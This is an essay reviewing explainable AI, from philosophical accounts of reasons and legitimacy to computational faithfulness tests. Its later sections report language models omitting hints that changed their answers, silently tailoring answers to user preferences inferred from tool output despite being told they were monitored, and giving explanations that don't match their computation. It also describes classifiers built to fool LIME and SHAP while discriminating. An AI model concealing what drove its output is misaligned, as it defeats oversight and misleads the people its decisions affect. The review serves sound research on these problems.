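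Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from what someone needs to know to be responsible for a decision. They imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who uses a hiring system that an outside body has accredited as reliable. Herbert ranks April, a Black woman, among the top three applicants for her experience, her Yale grades and her knowledge of a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't explain why. It may be biased against her, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgement. Baum and colleagues conclude that if he follows a biased recommendation he couldn't have recognised as biased, he is responsible for rejecting April but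 not for discriminating against her.

Herbert needs to compare his reasons with the system's. They might disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about what those facts count for. Baum and colleagues think that reason explanations would reveal this better than counterfactuals would. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. The bribe may have counted against her, or it may only have cancelled the credit she would have got for her degree, and Herbert might agree with one of these and not the other. The invented scores below show both possibilities for a system that recommends anyone who scores at least 60:

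| Effect of the bribe | Neither Yale nor bribe | Yale only | Bribe only | Yale and bribe (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the credit for Yale | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Counts against the applicant | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

April scores 50 under either rule and would have scored 70 without the bribe, so the counterfactual is true in both cases. The rules give different scores only to an applicant whose mother paid a bribe but who studied elsewhere.

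Baum and colleagues loosen the idea of a motivating reason so that it can apply to such systems. They count information as a system's reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They acknowledge that a neural network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one too complicated for people to understand. But when people explain human actions by giving reasons, those explanations are also rough approximations of something more complex, and people still find them useful. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that behaves like the original in similar cases and to which people can properly attribute reasons. They see LIME as a starting point for this, though the features it highlights are not yet reasons.

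### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken on both main kinds of theory about reasons. Causal or dispositional theories trace a motivating reason to states that cause an action or dispose the agent towards it. But people who act for a reason also take it to favour what they do, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever offers one must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker saw things that way, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and XAI methods don't meet these conditions.

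If a person said "It's a wolf, because there's snow", a listener could ask why snow mattered, and the person might answer that wolves live in cold places. LIME's output for the wolf classifier doesn't answer that question. The classifier relied on snow because of an accident in its training pictures, which explains the classification but doesn't reveal a point of view from which snow seemed to be good evidence.

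Zerilli could reply that he claimed only an analogy with belief. That would make the dispute partly about words, but Graff thinks the words matter because talk of reasons can create false expectations and may lead users to rely too much on a system. An applicant who hears that a model "considered" their income might assume it would also have noticed an obvious exception, such as a promotion that starts next month. A loan officer probably would notice, but a model that receives only last year's income has no information about the promotion.

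Graff recommends treating XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Zerilli would lose little by agreeing, since he accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs would serve equally well if they were brief and predicted accurately. Herbert wouldn't lose much either, because he could ask an engineer to run the case of an applicant with a bribe but no Yale degree. He could learn how the two facts combine from whether the score was 50 or 30, and then decide whether to treat them in the same way.

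Some researchers still hope to find something more like reasons inside networks. According to *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers has urged them to describe AI systems in terms of goals and models of the world, though he concedes that they don't yet have broad and reliable techniques for doing so. The paper offers a first step, based on a mathematical theory of reasons. Progress on this would make networks less opaque and so weaken part of Graff's case. Researchers would still have to show that the "reasons" they find are more than renamed causes, and that the network in some sense takes them to favour its output.

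### Language models that state their reasons

Graff's argument concerns systems that classify things. A language model can answer the question about snow, and would probably mention cold climates. On an interpretative theory, this answer helps only if it accurately describes what led to the output. A model trained on a great deal of text about wolves could produce the same sentence whether or not it was accurate, so researchers have to test its accuracy computationally.

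The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasons suggests a different test. According to *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026), Brandom holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker whose commitments prove incompatible can lose the right to assert them, and has to repair or withdraw what they said. For example, a loan officer who blames the missed payment may have to explain why the lender approved a neighbour who had also missed one. The officer can point to the neighbour's higher income or withdraw the explanation.

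Muhammad applied this standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated its opening position as a set of commitments and challenged them by making the model restate the matter in morally loaded terms and by telling it to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools people can use in reasoning, and that the models are not yet clear participants in the exchange. One answer from one model is very little evidence, and a different model might handle a withdrawal better.

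*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who give reasons for a decision tend to regulate their later behaviour to fit them. A loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch, and then blames a missed payment, may feel bound to treat missed payments the same way in later applications. The stated reason was a rationalisation at first, but it becomes a real reason for those later decisions. Systems that generate explanations of AI decisions don't regulate later decisions in this way, which undermines Zerilli's argument from parity. People may accept simple reasons from one another partly because giving a reason has this effect.

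A lender could have a program check every new decision against the explanations in earlier letters and send any conflict to staff. It would then make sense to treat an explanation as a commitment, but one made by the lender rather than the model.

### Trusting a model without an explanation

Babic and colleagues agree with Graff that methods such as LIME and SHAP don't supply motivating reasons, and they think searching for such reasons is a mistake. In their view, people affected by a decision need normative reasons, which humans can supply. They conclude that people can trust a model if it is reliable and its use is justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

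Babic and colleagues first argue that trust doesn't depend on understanding. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs, which weighs all the proper factors but reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

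The comparison with appeal courts is meant to show that the law already works this way. An American appeal judge generally accepts the facts that the trial court found and asks whether the ruling is justified, by checking whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge doesn't investigate what motivated the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor with a bias towards the police. People often don't know their own motives, and several sound lines of reasoning can lead to the same ruling.

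Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. LIME scores from the hospital would give him neither the real reason for his position nor a moral defence of it. A justification would address how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he could expect compared with other patients. It might also rest on a principle, such as never considering race, whatever the consequences.

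Some queues fail this test. Suppose the first 50 places in a queue of 100 go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom is Black and in position 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. They admit it would look different if a coin toss had set the order, since a neutral procedure can sometimes justify an unequal result. They would accept random allocation of scarce vaccines in an emergency, but find it a poor way to allocate kidneys in ordinary circumstances. They don't say whether a justification should rest on the procedure, the outcomes or both, because they expect this to depend on context.

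### Judging a decision whose grounds are hidden

We can judge an outcome without knowing what produced it. If Tom is less likely to benefit from a kidney than everyone ahead of him, his place may be defensible however the system arrived at it. Judging the grounds of the decision without that knowledge is harder, and several of Babic and colleagues' examples depend on those grounds.

People stop trusting the algorithm that penalises red sports cars because they can see the rule. In an opaque system, the same rule might go unnoticed for years. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients who join the queue drive red sports cars, and the rule cuts these drivers' chance of a kidney from 50% to 45%. On average, 45 of them would get a kidney instead of 50. But if each driver had an independent 50% chance, 45 or fewer would still get one about 18% of the time. An auditor who looked only at outcomes would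 have no firm grounds for suspicion, even if they thought to check this group. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that understanding can be enough to destroy trust, which is a good reason to want understanding.

The rule about race raises the same difficulty. "Race never counted" is a statement about how the system reached its decision, and no list of who received kidneys can establish it. Removing race from the inputs doesn't establish it either. Baum and colleagues point out that a hiring system can discriminate through an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode.

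In another example from Babic and colleagues, a hospital decides during a flu outbreak to treat the sickest patients first, and later finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. White patients may have been sicker, in which case the policy might still be sound. Or the hospital may have been worse at recognising illness in Black patients, which could undermine the policy. So whether the policy is justified depends on why the difference arose. The hospital might find out by comparing its estimates with how ill the patients turned out to be. This is a causal investigation, but it doesn't require anyone to look inside the model.

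Appeal courts also offer less support than they first appear to. An appeal judge reviews an opinion that the trial judge wrote. Tom's system produces only a position in a queue, so the hospital would have to write the opinion, perhaps without knowing whether it accurately described the decision. Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. Some motives therefore disqualify a ruling however well the judge defends it, and the courts need ways to discover them.

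People can sometimes know that the grounds for a decision are acceptable without knowing how the model combined them. Babic and colleagues describe a law school that agrees to consider only college grades and an entrance exam score, and uses a model to find the best weighting. Nobody needs to understand the weighting to know that an applicant's hobbies didn't influence the result. The lender's model is similar, since it receives only two facts. An applicant might still object if the weighting sometimes made better grades count against people. The approach is also hard to apply to models that take images or thousands of health record entries as input, and Babic and colleagues developed their argument with such models in mind.

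Their central distinction holds despite these objections. An accurate account of what caused a system's decision doesn't justify that decision, and a justification can be good without describing every step. But a hospital that says "we give kidneys to those who will benefit most, and race plays no part" is making claims about its system that might be false. The hospital needs enough explanation to check those claims, which may be far less than a full account of the model.

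### What the powerful owe the public

Babic and colleagues don't expect a model to justify itself. They doubt that anyone should automate justifications, because information about what most people believe doesn't settle what is right. If an automated decision is unjustified, they blame the people responsible for it. They wouldn't demand a justification for every algorithmic trade on a stock exchange, but they think patients competing for scarce medical care may have a right to one. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification.

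Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, bases the duty to explain on power. One person has power over another if they can shape the other's prospects, options or attitudes and the other cannot do the same to them. Software can concentrate such power. Many American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, to help decide whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company behind it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

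Lazar holds that good results are not enough to make power acceptable. It also matters how people exercise it, for example whether they follow known rules and let others challenge them, and whether they have the right to exercise it at all. He thinks this right has to come from democratic authorisation when someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards. They can't do so unless the powerful are able to explain their decisions.

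To show why secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter that the passer-by didn't drop. The constable can't prove the appointment, so Lazar doubts that the order gives the passer-by any reason to obey, which would mean the town has failed to give the constables authority.

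On this view, those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and also to the people they decide about. If the kidney queue put everyone in the right place, Tom might have no valid complaint, but the public still would if it couldn't tell who had set the rules or whether anyone had followed them. Lazar requires the powerful to be *able* to provide explanations, but not to explain every decision, and an account of the whole system may be enough. His argument is strongest for governments and large platforms. It less clearly covers a small lender whose applicants can easily go elsewhere, though it would apply more strongly if most lenders bought the same model.

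### The individual's claim

An account of the whole system may not help a particular applicant. Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, defends an individual right to explanation, and Lazar regards her argument as complementary to his. Her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes this as including the chance to present one's interests. People need to understand a system of rules well enough to pursue their goals within it, and they need to be able to hold someone to account for past mistakes and unfairness. For example, an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment needs to know that the payment affected the decision.

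Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg object that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a short summary of their article, MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. They accept that explanations are sometimes important. The mistaken file shows how the objection might work. Seeing the file would be enough to reveal the error, and the lender could correct it without explaining the model. The objection is less convincing when the data are right and the applicant disputes what the lender concluded from them.

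Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want explanations, because a person usually makes the final decision using the system's output. He is replying to writers who hold that accuracy is all that matters, such as Alex John London, who argues that preferring an explainable medical system to a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. In a study Buijsman cites, participants tried to recognise deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people working without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

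These studies show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because existing methods don't yet give people real understanding, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed for a specific task did help. He may be right, but his argument becomes hard to test if, whenever a method fails, researchers decide that it wasn't a real explanation.

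His argument about correcting mistakes depends less on such results. People can agree on all the facts and still dispute the reasoning, and they can't answer reasoning they haven't been told. Statistics about a system's accuracy and bias help the public challenge its use as a whole, but they don't show an applicant what went wrong in one case.

Buijsman leaves room for institutions to use opaque AI, but he wants people to be able to explain the final decision. He recommends against systems whose output is so close to the decision that a person only has to check it. A lender could follow this advice by using an opaque model to find relevant entries in bank statements and having a loan officer decide according to published criteria. The officer could then explain a refusal without mentioning the model. The decisions might be less accurate if the original model predicted default better than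 the officer. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, despite the problems of relying on it and correcting it, the argument from results no longer counts against it. The arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy would remain.

All these accounts place the duty on people and institutions, as some laws already do. But an institution can't fulfil the duty merely by putting an employee's name on the decision. A loan officer who knows only that the model estimated the risk at 60% can't tell the applicant whether the grounds were acceptable. The officer is in much the same position as Herbert, whom Baum and colleagues wouldn't hold responsible for discrimination he had no means of detecting. A lender that wants its officers to answer for refusals has to give them the information to judge the model's estimates and the authority to overrule them.

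## Computer tests of whether explanations match the model

A loan officer will often learn about a model's estimates from a program that computes explanations or from a language model writing about its own answer, and either could be wrong. Researchers can test such explanations without asking for anyone's opinion, by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation fits the result. These tests have exposed many false explanations. They are worse at showing that an explanation is true, because an explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another.

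### Scrambling the model

One way to test an explanation is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's settings with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. If a map stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, the map can't have been showing what the network learned. They also trained new networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. A map that depends on how images relate to their labels should change in this test too.

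Maps made from plain gradients passed both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, did not change however much of the network the researchers scrambled. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any trained model. An edge detector would also outline a bird, so the outline alone doesn't show that a network recognised the bird.

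Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of the model's layers, the bird was still visible in the method's map. But the positive and negative scores had changed so much that their ranking no longer correlated with the original, a change that someone looking at the maps could easily have missed.

A method that fails the test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network does. The researchers made images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, both plain backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that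 determined the label. *Feature salience* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake. A method that favours conspicuous features will seem accurate whenever those features happen to be the informative ones.

### A biased model with innocent scores

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on ordinary networks. A company with something to hide could also design its model to mislead an explanation method. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered copies of a case, many of which are unlike any real case. An altered loan application, for example, might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

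In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on altered copies of a case. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, then trained a second program to recognise altered copies. The combined model applied the biased rule to cases that looked real and a harmless rule to those that looked altered. With German credit data, the biased rule used only the applicant's gender, and the harmless one used only the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important, instead of gender, for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. With data on criminal defendants and a biased rule that used only race, the figures were 100% for LIME and 84% for SHAP.

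The combined model designed to fool LIME still made the biased decision in every test case. The one designed to fool SHAP did so less often, reproducing the biased decision for 80% of applicants in the German data.

LIME's scores were accurate in the sense that they described how the model treated the altered copies, but the model wasn't built to decide those cases. The trick wouldn't work on the lender's model with its two yes-or-no inputs, because every combination of them could belong to a real applicant. The trick would also be easy to detect without any explanation method, by comparing decisions about real men and real women.

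### Disagreement among methods and measures

Even without deception, explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often run into such disagreements. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all the interviewees knew that different methods' raw scores aren't comparable, but still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most.

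Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions. In the loan example, the linear fit to the nearest cases gave 30 for low income and 40 for the missed payment, while the Shapley values were 20 and 30. These explanations agree perfectly by both measures, since each puts the missed payment first.

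Real models gave worse results. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that classified news articles, the rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Images were the exception, as LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches rather than single pixels. Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists and researchers what they would do about conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

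Some of this disagreement is avoidable. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how methods handle features that interact or depend on each other, and reduces it by dividing cases into regions where these effects are small. In the loan example, if people are grouped by payment history, only income varies within each group, so the methods agree.

Agreement isn't proof of accuracy, though, because two methods can share a fault. A researcher would rather measure faithfulness directly, but the measures conflict too. Two common ones are sufficiency, which tests whether the named features are enough to keep the prediction high, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether removing them brings it down. Suppose a different lender's model starts at 10%, adds 35 points if the applicant has been bankrupt or has an unpaid court judgment (but no more for having both), and adds 15 for a low income. An applicant with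 all three problems gets 60%. The lender can name only one reason:

| Reason named | Estimate with only this problem | Estimate without this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 45% | 60% |
| Low income | 25% | 45% |

Bankruptcy is the more faithful reason by the sufficiency test, because on its own it keeps the estimate closer to 60% than low income does. But low income is more faithful by the comprehensiveness test, because removing the bankruptcy doesn't change the estimate while the court judgment remains.

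Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong, because "bankruptcy" on a refusal notice could mean either that the bankruptcy was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. No measure can be the right one until someone settles which is meant. They apply this argument to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons on these notices. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. The purpose of the notices supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unjustified.

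A test can also be too easy. One measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods that guarantee this property pass trivially.

### The impossibility theorem

People often use feature scores to predict how changing an input would change a model's output. For example, an applicant with a high score for income might conclude that earning slightly more would lower the estimate. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses for a large class of methods and models.

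The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some set of comparison cases, $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

An explanation method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method gives each input the score it would have got alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear.

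The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and that some of the comparison cases lie beyond the small changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

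Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the estimate. Its sensitivity is its chance of being right about a model where the estimate rises, and its specificity is its chance of being right about a model where the estimate falls, each taken for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every possible rule

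$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule that relies only on the scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

The proof shows that a model can have any local behaviour together with any score. A model with income as its only input is enough to see why:

| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 65% | 55% |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 60% | 60% |
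| £35,000 | 55% | 65% |
| £60,000 (the comparison case) | 10% | 10% |

Income gets 50 points in both models because the scores must add up to the difference between the applicant's estimate and the comparison case's. But an extra £5,000 of income would help the applicant in model A and harm them in model B. The score correctly explains why the applicant's estimate is so much higher than that of someone earning £60,000, but it doesn't show whether a small pay rise would help or harm the applicant.

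The guarantee fails because of the worst models, so typical ones might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used the scores to predict the effects of small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

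The theorem does not rule out every use of attribution methods. If a model is linear, most of them describe it correctly. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer. The theorem doesn't cover the lender's original model, because each of that model's inputs takes only two values. It also doesn't make Shapley values false, since they still divide up the difference they are meant to divide.

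Despite the theorem, a lender can still run the model again with a different income. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to find out whether a model responds to a feature. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this at least 92% of the time for one feature. Doing the same for ten features together would take about 20,000 trials. They conclude that researchers should decide exactly what they want to know and test for it directly.

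### Newer results on attribution

Recent work has extended these tests to the inside of language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model, then altered each feature's activity and compared the effect with the score. The size of the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26), but their direction did not correlate. Someone using the scores could guess better than chance which features mattered, but not which way they pushed the output.

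In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature with no ties. The core proof takes four lines, and they checked it in the proof assistant Lean. When two features carry nearly the same information, chance events in training determine which one a model relies on more. Two equally good models can therefore differ in which feature they rely on more, and a single ranking must be wrong about one of the models.

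Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender trained the model 20 times, SHAP might rank income first in about half the versions and the debt ratio first in the others. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability of this kind. The researchers recommend averaging the SHAP scores from 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the averages don't differ.

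Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant refused by one model needs to know what that model used, and an average over 25 models includes 24 that played no part in the refusal. The average is more useful to someone studying what predicts default. But the applicant might still want to know that the main reason for the refusal would have been different if training had started from another random number, since the model's reliance on that reason could be arbitrary even if the explanation reports it accurately.

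### The hint test

Language models add a new kind of explanation to test, the self-explanation, which is the model's own statement of why it gave an answer. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers hope to use it to spot misbehaviour. Checking all of the text against the network would be extremely difficult, so researchers introduce one known cause and see whether it appears in the text.

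The test begins with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers B. The researcher asks again but adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

$$\frac{\text{answers that the hint changed and the reasoning acknowledges}}{\text{answers that the hint changed}}$$

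Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Their explanations justified the wrong answers with arguments about the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

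Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so the omissions were not simply a way to save space.

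Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose settings anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in about 70% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

| Source of the suggested answer | Hint acknowledged |
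|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the grading program expects | 77.7% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the scores don't show that reasoning models have become much more honest since 2025. The definition has a large effect on the results. For the main figures, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which began by searching for telltale words, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint instead of 53.9%. The two rates can differ because a model can mention the professor and then argue for C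 as if the professor's opinion had made no difference.

Decision subjects who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. In a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, although a short answer might leave out the hint simply because it leaves out most things.

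### Cues from a user's files

A professor's opinion at the top of an exam question is an easy cue to notice. But language models now often work as agents that search files, read email and use other software, so a cue can come from almost anywhere. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. The questions had no agreed answer, and one concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue indicated what the user would like to hear, such as a liberal or conservative position.

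The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model would have to infer them. They then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The latter gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. This is a problem for monitoring because agents get much of their information through tools.

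To estimate how often a model follows a preference without saying so, Gema and colleagues multiply the share of answers that match the preference by the share of those whose reasoning doesn't record the decision. If half the answers match and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, the result is $0.5\times 0.6$, or 30%. But an answer can match by coincidence, since each question had only two sides. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers matched the cue. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue. The comparison between user messages and tools is more reliable than the absolute rates, because the cue had the same wording in both.

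### What a missing hint proves

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it by looking for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both a question and its logical opposite, and gives a different argument for each answer, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models did better on this test than other models but were not entirely faithful.

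A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an answer that changes after a hint might have changed without it. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Young's design partly guards against this problem by using settings meant to make the output repeatable and by counting a change only if the model moved to the particular wrong answer that the hint suggested.

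The test also checks only one cause at a time. Whether the reasoning mentions the professor doesn't show whether its other steps are accurate. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the network.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 36 + 59 and traced which internal features contributed to its answer, 95.

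They found two processes running side by side. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the equivalent of a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither was enough by itself, since "about 92" could be 91 or 94, and 25 and 85 also end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

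When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers found no carrying step when they traced the model's computation.

The model's account is easy to follow and correctly shows that 36 + 59 is 95. It is a good justification of the answer but an unfaithful explanation of how the model reached it. The method the model actually used is harder to recognise and wouldn't convince a teacher who wanted to see the working, so anyone who judged the two accounts by how much sense they made would choose the unfaithful one.

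The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain carrying, but learned to add in whatever way produced correct answers during training. Nothing in that process required the description to match the method, so it would be a mistake to call the model's account a lie.

Anthropic's tracing method studies a simplified substitute for the network and captures only part of its computation, so the diagram of the two processes is itself an explanation that could be incomplete or wrong. In this case, the model gave its explanation *after* answering. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, later steps can use the written digits, and the text may help produce the result. Researchers can test this by inserting a mistake into the reasoning or cutting it short. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier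 Claude models and found that the answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and much less in others.

### Self-explanations that predict behaviour

The evidence for self-explanations is better if the aim is to predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observer predicts what the model would say if some detail were different, first after seeing only the model's answer and then after seeing its explanation too. If the predictions improve, the explanation contained information about the model. Another language model can act as the observer, so the test can run without people. The paper finds that self-explanations do improve the predictions.

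*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reached the same conclusion with both language models and people as observers. Without an explanation, observers tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions, so a single figure would not describe it well.

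Models can also make predictions about themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to edit a text so that the model's verdict on it would change, then runs the model on the edited text to see whether it does. The study also measures the size of the edit, because a model could change the verdict by rewriting the whole text without revealing what the verdict had depended on.

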